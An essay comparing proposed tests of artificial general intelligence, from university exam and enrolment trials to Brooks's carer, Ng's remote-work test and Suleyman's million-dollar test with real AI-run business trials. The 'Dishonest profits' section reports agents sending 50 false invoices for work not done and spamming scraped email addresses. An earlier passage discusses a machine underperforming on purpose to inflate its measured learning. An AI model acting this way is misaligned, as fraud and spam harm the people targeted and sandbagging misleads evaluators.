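Scarfe, Watcham, Clarke and Roesch (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, invented 33 students at the University of Reading and submitted GPT-4's answers under their names for online exams in five psychology modules. The markers did not know about the experiment and failed to flag 94% of the submissions. GPT-4's grades averaged about half a degree class higher than those of real students, though they were lower in the final-year module. The experiment closely matches the 2011 condition because the markers judged the machine as they judged everyone else. However, the invented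 students took part only in the exams.

*Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024), by Borges, Foroutan, Bayazit and colleagues, covered much more of a university's teaching, using questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. They put the questions to GPT-4 in eight different ways. It answered 65.8% correctly on average, and for 85.1% of the questions, at least one of the eight methods produced a correct answer. The 65.8% figure is closer to a grade, because a student hands in one answer. To get 85.1%, a student would have to pick out the correct answer from the eight attempts every time there was one, which would require already knowing most of the material.

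A study at the University of Illinois came closest to testing an AI on a complete course. In *The Lazy Student's Dream* (2025), Puthumanaillam and Ornik gave ChatGPT all 115 pieces of work from a semester-long course on control systems, the mathematics of keeping things like aircraft stable. They put in as little effort as a lazy student would. ChatGPT earned 82.24%, a B, compared with a class average of 84.85%. It did best on structured assignments and worst on open-ended projects.

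These studies used models that are out of date, and today's models would very probably get higher grades, but a higher grade would not show that a model had learned from the course. The models in Reading and Lausanne received only questions and no teaching. Goertzel's robot student would spend the semester in the classroom, and a few machines have done something like that.

### AI systems admitted as students

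Bina48, a talking robot, took a 16-week course in the philosophy of love at Notre Dame de Namur University in California in 2017. According to Inside Higher Ed, it had been a guest speaker in William Barry's classes for several years, and Barry suggested the course after it told a class that it wanted to go to college. Axios' *This robot went to college* (2017) reports that Bina48 listened and replied over Skype, joined a debate with cadets at the West Point military academy, and finished with a grade of "superior quality". Barry said that the robot could modify its store of knowledge during the course. He was not a neutral examiner, since he had worked with its developers to prepare it for college and then taught the class. Bina48 next signed up for a course on the ethics of emerging technologies, but a degree requires far more than two courses.

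The University of Applied Arts Vienna admitted an AI called Flynn to its digital art programme in 2025. Two students there, Chiara Kristler and Marcin Ratajczyk, had built it from existing tools for producing text, speech and images. Min (2025) reports in *This AI successfully applied to become an art student at a university* that Flynn went through the standard application, with a portfolio, an interview and a suitability test. Liz Haas, the head of the department, explained that nobody had thought to write a rule requiring students to be human.

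Flynn began attending selected classes in March 2025, before its official enrolment that autumn. Someone had to set it up on a laptop or tablet each time. It could listen throughout but spoke only when prompted, because its makers feared it would otherwise dominate the conversation. Taking a class as humans do includes judging when to speak, which Flynn's makers decided for it.

Kristler said that Flynn was evolving with every interaction. *Meet Flynn* (Wu, 2025) describes a database that records Flynn's "memory", which Flynn draws on to make images for its assignments. That is a kind of learning, much as a student's notes are. But Kristler and Ratajczyk also chose which of its images to use and adjusted the instructions and preferences in its memory. A human student who had comparable help would not get full credit. Adams and colleagues required an AGI to take on new tasks without help from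 its programmers, and Flynn did not meet that requirement.

Lecturers were pleased with Flynn's contributions, and it was due to receive grades like any other student. Ratajczyk hoped it would graduate before its makers did. During its first months as an enrolled student in Vienna, Flynn was also a museum exhibit. *Between Code and Care*, from simskultur, describes a show in Linz, from August 2025 to March 2026, where visitors could sit at a student desk and talk to Flynn.

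The Shanghai Theatre Academy's robot, Xueba 01, is nearer to what Goertzel described, because it has a body and a four-year degree programme. It is a 1.75-metre humanoid that the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology developed from a robot that had come third in a half marathon for humanoids. Wang (2025), in *Humanoid robot enrolls in doctoral drama program*, reports that it was admitted as a doctoral candidate at a ceremony during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that summer.

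Xinhua's *China's first robot PhD student embarks on artistic AI journey* (2025) describes some of the robot's training. Engineers record professional opera performers with motion capture and turn the recordings into training data. One of the robot's supervisors, Yang Qingqing, explains a character's background and motives, and the robot proposes a way to perform the part. Its other supervisor, Li Qingdu, said that it could "sing" pieces from several kinds of Chinese opera but that its movements were not yet smooth or graceful.

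The conversations with Yang resemble what a drama student does. The motion capture is different because engineers collect the data and train the system on it, and a human student can't learn gestures that way. Xueba 01 also started at doctoral level without the degrees a human applicant would normally need.

Zhu (2025), who interviewed Yang for a Shanghai newspaper, describes the programme as a teaching-reform project, and the academy did not present it as a test of general intelligence. Zhu also reports that the robot's admission letter carried a virtual student number. In the interview, the robot said that if it failed, Yang would give it to a theatre museum as the first performing robot to fail a doctorate. Yang called the programme an experiment with an unknown outcome and said she would accept failure.

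| System | Enrolled in | How it attended | Help from people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bina48 | One course, 2017 | Skype | Course teacher and developers prepared it | Passed, signed up for another |
| Flynn | Digital art programme, 2025 | Laptop or tablet | Makers chose images and edited memory | Museum exhibit, 2025–26 |
| Xueba 01 | Four-year doctorate, 2025 | In person | Engineers train it on recorded performers | Due to finish in 2029 |

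None of these systems appears to have earned a degree yet. If one does, the examiners' reasons for awarding it will matter. Flynn's lecturers regarded it partly as a work of art, and one praised it for getting people talking. An art school may reasonably give a diploma for that, but the diploma would not be evidence that Flynn can learn whatever a human student can.

### Passing the exams without learning from the course

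The language models in the coursework studies can do the academic work but did not need the teaching. The enrolled systems, Flynn and Xueba 01, receive teaching, but people outside the classroom do much of the work of turning it into improvement.

A model that passed every exam in a physics degree but learned nothing from the course would pass the test under the 2011 wording and fail it under the 2012 wording. The 2012 wording gives the better answer, because a person's degree is evidence that they can learn. Someone who has learned thirty subjects in three years can presumably learn another, and an employer who hires a history graduate to run a warehouse relies on this. The model could do thermodynamics before the first lecture, so its degree is no evidence of whether it could learn to run the warehouse. Goertzel's test depended on the fact that people have to learn the material to pass,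 and an exam result alone does not show whether a model did so.

Physics teachers have a way to measure what a course adds. They test students before and after it, and divide the improvement by the largest improvement that was possible:

gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

Normalized gain is the improvement in a score divided by the largest improvement possible. Richard Hake used it in 1998 to compare courses taken by some 6,000 students. A student who scores 20% before a course and 80% after it has a gain of 60/80, or 0.75. A model that scores 80% both times has a gain of zero, even though both would graduate with the same mark.

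A defender of the model could reply that it did its learning during training. A well-read adult may also arrive at university knowing most of the syllabus, and nobody thinks less of her for it. But she chose her own books and can choose others, while the model's developers selected its training data and ran the training. Models can also learn from material they are given, and may do so very well, but an exam on material they already know doesn't measure that ability.

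Critics of the test saw part of this problem long before machines could pass the exams. The University of Texas at Arlington's *Paper Summary* of the preschool proposal objects that a college student test ignores how a machine acquires its skills. This is true of the test's 2011 wording but not its 2012 wording. Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, commented under Goertzel and Wigmore's post that a coffee-making robot would interest him only if it had a history of learning its skills, including making coffee. Goertzel agreed that this was sensible but pointed out that developers could cheat by programming in the finished ability and having the system reveal it step by step, as if it were growing up.

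The same trick would defeat Hake's measure, since a machine could do badly on the first test on purpose. Examiners can prevent this by teaching something that did not exist when the developers finished their work. For example, linguists could invent a language and write a ten-week course in it. The machine would take the course with human beginners, get the same corrections and sit the same final exam, and its developers could not change it until after the exam.

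The examiners could also make a comparison that is impossible with people, by sending one copy of the system to class, keeping another away, and giving both the exam. If the copy that attended scored 75% and the absent one 15%, the course must have made the difference. If they scored the same, either the exam was so easy that the machine could work out the answers from the questions, or the copy that attended had learned nothing in ten weeks.

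This would test learning from teaching much better than a physics degree does, but would cover far less. To match the breadth and length of Goertzel's test, a university would have to invent several subjects, some with laboratory work, and make later courses depend on earlier ones.

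## Tests built on a single occupation: Brooks's two workers and Ng's remote professional

Inventing several new subjects to test one machine would be a lot of work for a university, and running Nilsson's test across the whole economy would be far more. Some researchers have instead based a test on one demanding occupation. Feigenbaum (2003), in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, chose the elite scientist. Examiners pick three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a member of the US National Academies questions a machine and a fellow member without knowing which is which, and can set problems or ask for explanations and theories. The machine passes if at least one of the three judges cannot reliably tell which one is the human. Feigenbaum wanted to measure depth of reasoning because he thought Turing's game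 mainly measured breadth. A pass is therefore weak evidence of generality, especially as the machine can fail in two of the three fields.

A machine can also fail by performing too well. Feigenbaum noted that an "ultraintelligent" computer would be easy to spot because it would offer theories that no human had reached. This is already a practical problem in mathematics. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) mentions that OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said that one of its internal models generated the proof. A mathematician who received that proof in reply to a question would know which player was the machine. Coaching is another problem, because *Artificial Intelligence in Humans* (2013) argues that a person merely trained to answer like an expert might be hard to tell from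 a real one. Feigenbaum's extended version makes coaching harder by requiring the machine to keep up with new research in its field and retake the test every two years, passing at least once in four years.

### Brooks's carer and planner

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted a broader test than Turing's because "stupid chat bots" had done well on that one. *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (Brooks, 2018) proposed two jobs that a machine would have to do as well as a person could be expected to in similar circumstances.

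Brooks's first worker is an elder care worker, a robot that lives with an older man he calls Rodney for ten or twenty years. It is meant to provide physical help, not companionship, so that Rodney can stay in his own home. At first it tidies up, so it has to throw away used tissues but not socks. It also gets things down from high shelves and may start to cook. Later it steadies Rodney in the bathroom, and eventually it lifts him in and out of bed and helps him use the toilet.

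Much of the job is social. The robot has to know who is in the house and whom to keep out. When Rodney's daughter visits, it might whisper to her that he is cranky today because of his medicine. His grandchild may grow from a baby into a doctor, and will not want the robot to keep treating her like a baby. As Rodney starts to lose his words, the robot has to work out what he means by "the red thing over there". One morning it may notice that his pyjamas are wet, and he may ask it not to tell his children or his doctor. Brooks expects early robots to follow a fixed rule here. A robot with human-level intelligence would have to weigh Rodney's privacy against his health and explain its decision.

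The second job, services logistics planner, needs no body. Clients talk to the planner and send it documents, and it designs a workplace for them. Brooks's example is a hospital ward for dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. The planner decides on the walls, machines, staff and opening hours. It has to work out for itself that visitors get bored, that they and the patients need different snacks, and that on a bad travel day several patients will arrive late for treatment they cannot miss. It also has to argue with reviewers who want to save money by cutting something important, and answer an insurer's questions about fire safety.

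Brooks stipulates that this is the first dialysis ward ever designed, so that nobody can train the planner on thousands of earlier ones. In practice, language models have already been trained on text about dialysis wards, and an examiner cannot remove what they learned from it. The examiner would need a project with no precedent, perhaps a clinic for a treatment invented last month.

A reader commented under the essay that people often design things badly the first time, so a planner that got everything right would be superintelligent. Brooks compares the planner to a person in similar circumstances, which should allow for some mistakes. But he also writes that the planner must get details "incredibly correct", which few people would manage on a first attempt.

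Brooks says he could equally have chosen other jobs, because most human occupations are about as subtle. Still, the two he chose complement each other well. The carer needs hands and gets to know one household over many years. The planner works on a problem that is new to everyone, and the job can be done without a body, so a disembodied program could still be tested on it.

### The abilities behind the jobs

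In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, Brooks lists seven abilities that machines lacked in 2018, most of which come from the two jobs.

| Ability | Carer | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Recognise a red object in any light | Understand the world as people see it |
| Manipulation | Lift and dress a frail person | Not needed |
| Reading | Follow furniture instructions | Use the hospital's policy documents |
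| Diagnosis | Notice that the toilet does not flush | Find faults in its design by simulation |
| Using maps | Judge where Rodney can walk | Predict how people will move around the ward |
| Bonding with people | Live with Rodney for years | – |
| Programming | – | – |

Brooks included programming, partly for fun, to answer people who feared an AI would soon improve itself by rewriting its own code. He sent two colleagues a tiny program without meaningful names, and one worked out that it reversed a list. He wrote that machines were "about as far away as it is possible to be" from understanding and writing code in this way.

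This was the ability he thought furthest off, but machines acquired it within a few years. Robot hands have improved much more slowly. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, expects the dexterity of deployable humanoids to "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to be near people unless engineers find new mechanical designs. Makers can reduce the danger by building lighter robots, but a light robot cannot hold up an unsteady person.

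### Why Brooks set no exam

Brooks sets no pass mark for either job. He compares them to a PhD, which nobody earns by passing a single multiple-choice test, and thinks people would have to keep challenging the machines and evaluating them "over many years". In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, he also rejects competitions because he expects entrants to game the rules. He would let the market choose the best carers and planners.

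The best carer on sale may still be a narrow machine, even though markets are good at showing which product people prefer. A family might buy a robot whose only skill is lifting, because it costs less than a nurse. An owner's affection for a robot doesn't show that it understands him, either. Brooks describes Kismet, a robot head that his student Cynthia Breazeal built in the 1990s, which spoke in nonsense syllables and understood no English. A visitor who did not know this still took turns talking with it and got it to look at his watch.

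Brooks distrusts exams because a machine can perform well on one without the competence that the result would indicate in a person. In 1961, a program by James Slagle beat MIT students on a first-year calculus exam but was far from able to complete the rest of the degree. To guide research, Brooks again lists the four childhood abilities that Nilsson had borrowed from him, including the object recognition of a two-year-old. During one of his talks, he held up a key that a two-year-old had never seen, and she told him what it was. He wants people to judge a machine's abilities after spending a long time with both the machine and children.

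Brooks's two jobs are not yet an operational test because he sets no pass condition. Two groups of observers could watch the same robot for five years and disagree, with no way to settle it. Still, careful observers might judge a robot better by watching it work than by giving it any exam.

### Ng's remote professional

The AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng did supply a pass condition for his proposal, which he calls the Turing-AGI Test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom, but no webcam. A judge then designs several days of work that a remote employee could do on that computer. For example, the subject might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does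 the work as well as a skilled human.

Ng's test does not require the machine to pass as human, as Turing's does. Ng writes that the Loebner Prize showed programs had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, and that developers now want AI that does useful work. The judge can still ask for anything, as in Turing's test, and the subject does not know the work in advance. When developers know which tasks are in a benchmark, they end up tuning their models to it, at least indirectly. A fixed set of tasks also measures only a "narrow sliver" of intelligence.

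Because it includes training and feedback, Ng's test can measure how well a machine learns a job, whereas GDPval and the Remote Labor Index score only finished work. How much it measures learning depends on whom the examiners hire for comparison. An experienced call centre operator already knows most of what the training covers. An accountant who has never worked in a call centre would have to learn it, so comparing the machine with her would give a better measure of how well it learns. Ng's description of the human as a "skilled professional" fits both the operator and the accountant.

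The number of jobs tested also matters. Ng considers AI that can do "any intellectual task that a human can" a reasonable definition of AGI, but a machine could pass his test by doing well at the work one judge chooses. To be 95% confident that a machine can do at least 90% of remote jobs, examiners would need to see it pass 29 randomly chosen jobs without a failure, because a machine that could do exactly 90% would have a 0.9²⁹, or roughly 5%, chance of passing them all. At three days each, the tests would take 87 days of work from the machine and as many from the human professionals. A large AI company could easily afford this, and could shorten the testing by running copies of the machine in parallel.

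Ng wanted a test mainly to counter hype. He complained that businesses claimed to be close to AGI by lowering the bar, and that this misled students choosing what to study and executives choosing what to fund. He thought it would be good if every system failed his test, because that would make an investment bubble less likely. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, soon provided an example of the kind of claim Ng complained about when he said in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society pointed out that Huang gave no particular definition or test.

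### No trial yet, and little criticism

No one appears to have run Ng's test, and he mentioned a competition only as a possibility. He has continued to give his opinion on AI's progress without test results. In an interview that Huxiu's *吴恩达最新访谈* (2026) summarises in Chinese, he said that AGI was still decades away and that AI could perhaps do 30–40% of the tasks in many jobs. According to IANS's *AI unlikely to cause mass job losses, reskilling will create opportunities* (2026), he told a conference in October that current systems could not yet eliminate the vast majority of jobs.

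If his 30–40% figure is right, machines would fail any test in which the judge included the rest of the job. The best model still fails more than half the projects on the Remote Labor Index, though it might do much better if a judge chose call centre work instead of design.

The most direct criticism is in *The Batch: Turing-AGI Test*, a post on the forum of Ng's company DeepLearning.AI. The post praises the idea but doubts that a judge can invent anything truly new. Even an unfamiliar call centre program has menus, instructions and procedures like those in a model's training data, so the model might succeed by recombining familiar patterns without learning anything on the job.

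People also recombine what they know. A new operator who has used other software doesn't have to learn what a menu is, and nobody marks her down for that. The objection matters more if the judge wants to know whether the machine can learn. The job should then depend on facts that the subject can discover only by doing it. For example, an imaginary company's real refund rules could contradict its manual, and only the supervisor's corrections would reveal them. A machine that still follows the manual on the third day has not learned the job, even if it was fluent from the start.

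CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a news item from an AI research centre at Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* that opposes judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human. That objection would apply to Feigenbaum's and Brooks's tests as well as Ng's. It concerns what the tests are meant to measure more than how well they would measure it.

### How the proposals compare

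| Proposal | Breadth | Length | Body | What builders can prepare for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feigenbaum's scientist | Three technical fields | Rounds of questions | No | The chosen fields |
| Brooks's carer | Everything one household needs | Many years | Yes | Homes and old people in general |
| Brooks's planner | One large, unprecedented project | One project, then years of others | No | Buildings and organisations in general |
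| Ng's professional | Any remote job the judge chooses | Several days | No | Remote work in general |

Ng's test leaves the least room for special preparation, because builders do not know which job the judge will choose. But it excludes all manual work, and many of the problems that make a job difficult take longer than a few days to appear. For example, if an operator promises a customer a refund next month, the test will end before the customer can complain that it never came.

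Brooks's carer has to deal with the consequences of what it did years ago, which makes the job a much better test of memory and judgment. However, its makers know years in advance that it will be looking after an old person at home, so they can design its hands, sensors and training for that, just as Google's engineers mapped the roads for their self-driving car.

### Can one job stand for generality?

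The carer's job is probably the best candidate for a single job that could test for general intelligence, since it combines physical, social and practical work. But how much the job demands depends on how the employer describes it. Suppose a company sells a care robot with a contract that lists twelve duties, including cooking, washing and lifting. Its engineers write a program for each duty, add a language model for conversation and have the robot phone a human helper when anything unexpected happens. Rodney might be happy with the robot for years, even though it would not be generally intelligent.

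The job in Brooks's essay is much broader, because Rodney can ask the robot for anything he might ask of a person. One day he orders flat-pack furniture. The robot has to notice the delivery, get the boxes up the steps, open them without damaging the parts, find the instructions and put the furniture together. Brooks specifies that there are no graduate students to help, as there would be in a typical laboratory demonstration. The next day Rodney might want help with a letter from the tax office or an opponent for a card game he has just invented. Nobody could write a program for every request in advance, so a robot that handled nearly all of them would have to be fairly general.

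This evidence gets its strength from the variety of Rodney's requests rather than from elder care itself. A hotel guest or a ship's captain could make equally unpredictable demands. In Ng's test, the judge makes such demands deliberately.

An excellent human carer may never have to learn statistics or plan a hospital ward, and nobody would doubt her general intelligence for that reason. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an essay that makes a similar point in favour of AI, that we credit people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than current language models provide. But as with the driving test, it is much less safe to infer other abilities from one in machines than in people, so a robot's success in Rodney's bathroom is a poor guide to what it could do elsewhere.

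Brooks describes the carer and the planner as separate agents, so two specialised systems could do the two jobs without either being general. Examiners could instead have a successful machine carer retrain as a planner, without any changes by its makers, and compare its progress with that of a human carer given the same teaching. A machine that did well at both jobs would be a much more convincing candidate for general intelligence than one that had spent twenty years becoming a perfect carer.

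The makers could also interfere during the care job. Brooks expects the robot to manage its own software upgrades. If Rodney's grandchild becomes a teenager and the manufacturer sends out an update for dealing with teenagers, the engineers, not the robot, have done the adapting. Freezing the software for twenty years would prevent this, but examiners would then be testing a machine that its makers had long since replaced. Examiners could save time by putting copies of the robot in thirty homes for a year, with owners at different stages of old age, but a one-year test wouldn't require any copy to notice a grandchild growing up.

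## Suleyman's million-dollar test

Mustafa Suleyman proposed a test that a machine passes by making enough money. The machine finds its own work, whereas in Ng's test a judge assigns it. Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, was running the start-up Inflection AI when he published the idea in 2023, and now heads Microsoft's AI division.

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) proposes what he calls the Modern Turing Test. An AI gets $100,000 and has to make $1 million "on a retail web platform in a few months". It would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiate contracts, and create and run the marketing. A person may still approve decisions at various points, open a bank account and sign documents, but the AI has to do the rest.

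Suleyman doesn't specify whether the $1 million is revenue or profit. If it is revenue, a shop that sold $1 million of phone cases and spent $1.05 million would pass, despite losing half of its initial $100,000. Fortune (2023) describes the test as turning $100,000 of seed money into $1 million, which suggests the business has to end with $1 million, a profit of $900,000.

### A stage before AGI

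Suleyman proposed this test to show when AI had reached what he called artificial capable intelligence (ACI), a stage between the AI of 2023 and AGI at which a system could pursue complicated goals with little supervision. He wanted to know what a machine could do in the world, not whether it was "intelligent as such". He expected ACI to arrive "long before we get to an AGI" and wanted the test to warn people when it did. Because most of the world's economic output passes through screens that an AI could use, he thought a system that passed could do nearly everything a company does, with a small team of people overseeing it.

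Later lists often leave this out and group the test with the coffee test and the robot college student as a way to confirm human-level AGI. Part of the confusion probably comes from the name, since Turing's original game was about whether machines think. Suleyman has kept the two stages apart. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) quotes him in January 2026 describing ACI as a milestone on the way to AGI. By then he was asking whether an agent could "legally" turn $100,000 into $1 million, which adds a legal condition but drops the retail platform and the time limit.

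The test is much easier without those two restrictions. Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, objected that a spreadsheet script could pass by picking mutual funds, given enough time. At 7% a year, $100,000 takes about 34 years to grow to $1 million, so the script would satisfy the 2026 wording but not the original. A program could pass faster by gambling. A three-number bet in American roulette pays 11 to 1 and wins 3 times in 38, so a program that bet all $100,000 this way would have about an 8% chance of having more than $1 million after one spin.

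In 2023, Suleyman thought something like this could be "as little as two years away". *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*, a report from the 2024 World Economic Forum, says he expected AI to create and run its own business within five years. In February 2026, according to Stellar Moments' summary of a newspaper interview, he believed models would pass his test that year. None appears to have done so by early December.

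### From a simulated vending machine to a real one

People were already giving AI money before Suleyman published his essay. ACS, an Australian professional body for computing, reports that the writer Jackson Fall gave GPT-4 a $100 budget in March 2023. GPT-4 told him to buy a cheap web domain and set up a site earning commission on eco-friendly products. Suleyman wanted an AI to go well beyond this kind of advice. He named planning and reliable memory among the technical problems developers still had to solve.

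Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, built a benchmark to find out whether models could manage a simple business for a long time without losing track of it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the test, in which models ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices. The same model could do well in one run and badly in the next.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives each model $500 and runs for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. A model that cannot pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row goes bankrupt. GPT-6 Astra leads the published ranking with an average final balance of $15,514.70 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,181.87.

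Astra's result is 31 times its starting balance, far more than the tenfold increase that Suleyman asked for. But one vending machine can sell only a limited number of drinks. Andon estimates, according to Epoch AI, that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, so even an excellent manager who started with $100,000 would fall far short of $1 million. In Vending-Bench, the AI is given a business to run, but to pass Suleyman's test it would have to find one that can grow.

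Simulated customers are also easier to deal with than real ones. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes about the first month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while Andon's employees restocked the shop and acted as its wholesaler without telling the agent.

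Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. After an employee questioned the discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

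A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared once Claudius had newer models and better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was an instruction to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent acting as chief executive was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds and granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

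In June 2026, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better with the office machine. That may be true in an office, but PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal journalists talked the agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

### Trials with bigger ambitions

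Andon has also given an agent the same stake as in Suleyman's test. According to *World's first AI store manager*, an episode of Kim Komando's podcast from September 2026, an agent named Luna received $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco, where it signed a lease and hired staff. That month, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised a reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. A Google Gemini model ran Andon's café in Stockholm on a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took $5,700 in sales in its first month and spent over $16,000. Some of that spending went on setting up the café, but the agent also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees.

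The trial closest to Suleyman's idea is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, from December 2026. Three leading models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) sets out the rules. The models had bank accounts, debit cards, email and web hosting. They could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and sell something customers couldn't get from a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money.

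| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon said Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, a conclusion based more on pessimism than on data.

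Fable came closer to running a real business. It sold energy-code reports to builders and same-day programmes for funerals, but it spent too much on advertising. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Its five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013 between them, so they spent about $1,711. With the same spending and the human rate of sales per click, they would have taken in about $1,642 and almost broken even. This fits Andon's conclusion that models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The tenfold return in Suleyman's test is much further off, although he would allow months instead of three days.

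These losses leave out the cost of running the models, which can be larger than all the other costs. In another trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the agents spent about $360 on real-world transactions and $2,800 on computing. Suleyman doesn't say whether the AI has to pay for its own computing out of the $100,000. If it doesn't have to, it could pass the test while costing its owner more than it earned.

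### What one success would show

Using money to measure AI, as in the profit threshold reported in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, is appealing partly because a bank balance is easy to check. It is much harder to tell how much of the money came from skill.

Suppose one online venture in fifty makes a tenfold return by luck, perhaps because a celebrity posts a picture of the product. A hundred developers each give an AI $100,000, and one of the AIs makes $1 million. Its developer announces that it has passed Suleyman's test.

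Luck alone would produce an average of 100 × 1/50 = 2 successes, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. One success in a hundred attempts is therefore no evidence of skill. Six successes would be impressive, because the chance of getting at least that many by luck is below 2%. But the public may never learn how many attempts there were, since developers who fail have little reason to advertise it.

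Examiners could require developers to register each attempt in advance, but a single registered success would still be weak evidence if skilled machines are rare. Suppose 100 machines out of 10,000 are skilled, and a skilled machine passes half the time while an unskilled one passes 2% of the time. Then 50 skilled machines and 198 unskilled ones pass, so only about 20% of the winners are skilled. If all the winners try again with a new product, about 25 skilled machines and 4 unskilled ones pass, which raises the skilled share to about 86%.

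In this example, half the skilled machines fail on their first attempt, so a failure doesn't show much either. Passing the test is not necessary for general intelligence because, as Hackaday pointed out, most people would fail it.

The million-dollar target also rewards gambling. A machine that reliably turned $100,000 into $800,000 would fail every time, while one that lost everything in 49 attempts out of 50 would sometimes pass. Investors would prefer the first. Ranking machines by average profit would fix this, but when every business loses money, as on MMM-Bench, the ranking favours the machine that does the least. Examiners could do better by giving human entrepreneurs the same stake and deadline and comparing the full range of their results with the machines'.

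A machine that passes the test through skill may still not be general, because it chooses its own business. Its developers could spend a year building a program that only designs, advertises and sells personalised T-shirts. If it made $1 million, it would pass the test, but it would be a very good narrow AI rather than a general one. In Ng's test, the judge prevents this by choosing the work after the developers have finished.

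### Dishonest profits

Bottleneck Labs gave each of its seven agents $300, a computer and 72 hours, and told each to make as much money as possible. None earned anything from customers. One of them, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, offered to check people's code. When email providers limited its messages, it sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work it had not done. Bottleneck's staff stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices. If the recipients had paid a quarter of the total, the agent would have collected more than ten times the $300 it started with.

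Suleyman's later condition that the AI must make its money legally would rule out profit from false invoices, but it might not rule out everything else the agents did. Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, took job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them advertisements for a CV service. One recipient complained of getting about three emails a day.

An AI may also break the law without realising it. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an Anthropic employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Examiners would therefore have to check how the AI earned its money and wait to count it until customers had had time to complain or ask for refunds.

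### Human helpers

Suleyman's test lets a person "approve various points", which could give the AI a lot of help. Suppose an AI proposes 40 products, 39 of them hopeless, and an experienced retail buyer approves only the good one. The buyer has followed the rules but made the most important decision in the business. Examiners could limit this help by letting the person reject only illegal or dangerous proposals, and by publishing a record of every rejection.

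Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to check each purchase. Anthropic acknowledges that even in the second phase its agents needed "a great deal of human support", partly to get them out of trouble with customers. In Stockholm, people made and served the food. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that Andon formally employed every worker, so the agent had the support of an experienced employer.

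Hiring people is a normal part of business, so an AI that manages them well deserves credit. Luna managed staff, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna forgot its own lateness policy and needed a reminder before it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The AI should get less credit if employees quietly correct such mistakes. For example, if a barista notices that the agent forgot to order bread and buys some on the way to work, the agent's accounts improve but don't record the help.

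### The test changes the market

Unlike an exam question, a business opportunity gets harder to profit from as more people pursue it. Suppose an AI finds a product that nobody sells yet and that could make $900,000 in profit. If a hundred copies of the same model take the test at once, many of them may well have the same idea. If they all do, and share the profit equally, each makes $9,000 and fails. In practice they would probably make less, because they would undercut one another and bid up the price of the same advertisements. A version of Andon's vending benchmark in which several agents run machines at the same location leads to price wars.

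Customers may also behave differently when they know the seller is an AI. Some buy out of curiosity, while others try to trick it, as Anthropic's staff did. Anthropic noticed that its employees tired of this after several months, so Claudius faced an easier market by the end of the experiment, which may explain part of its improvement.

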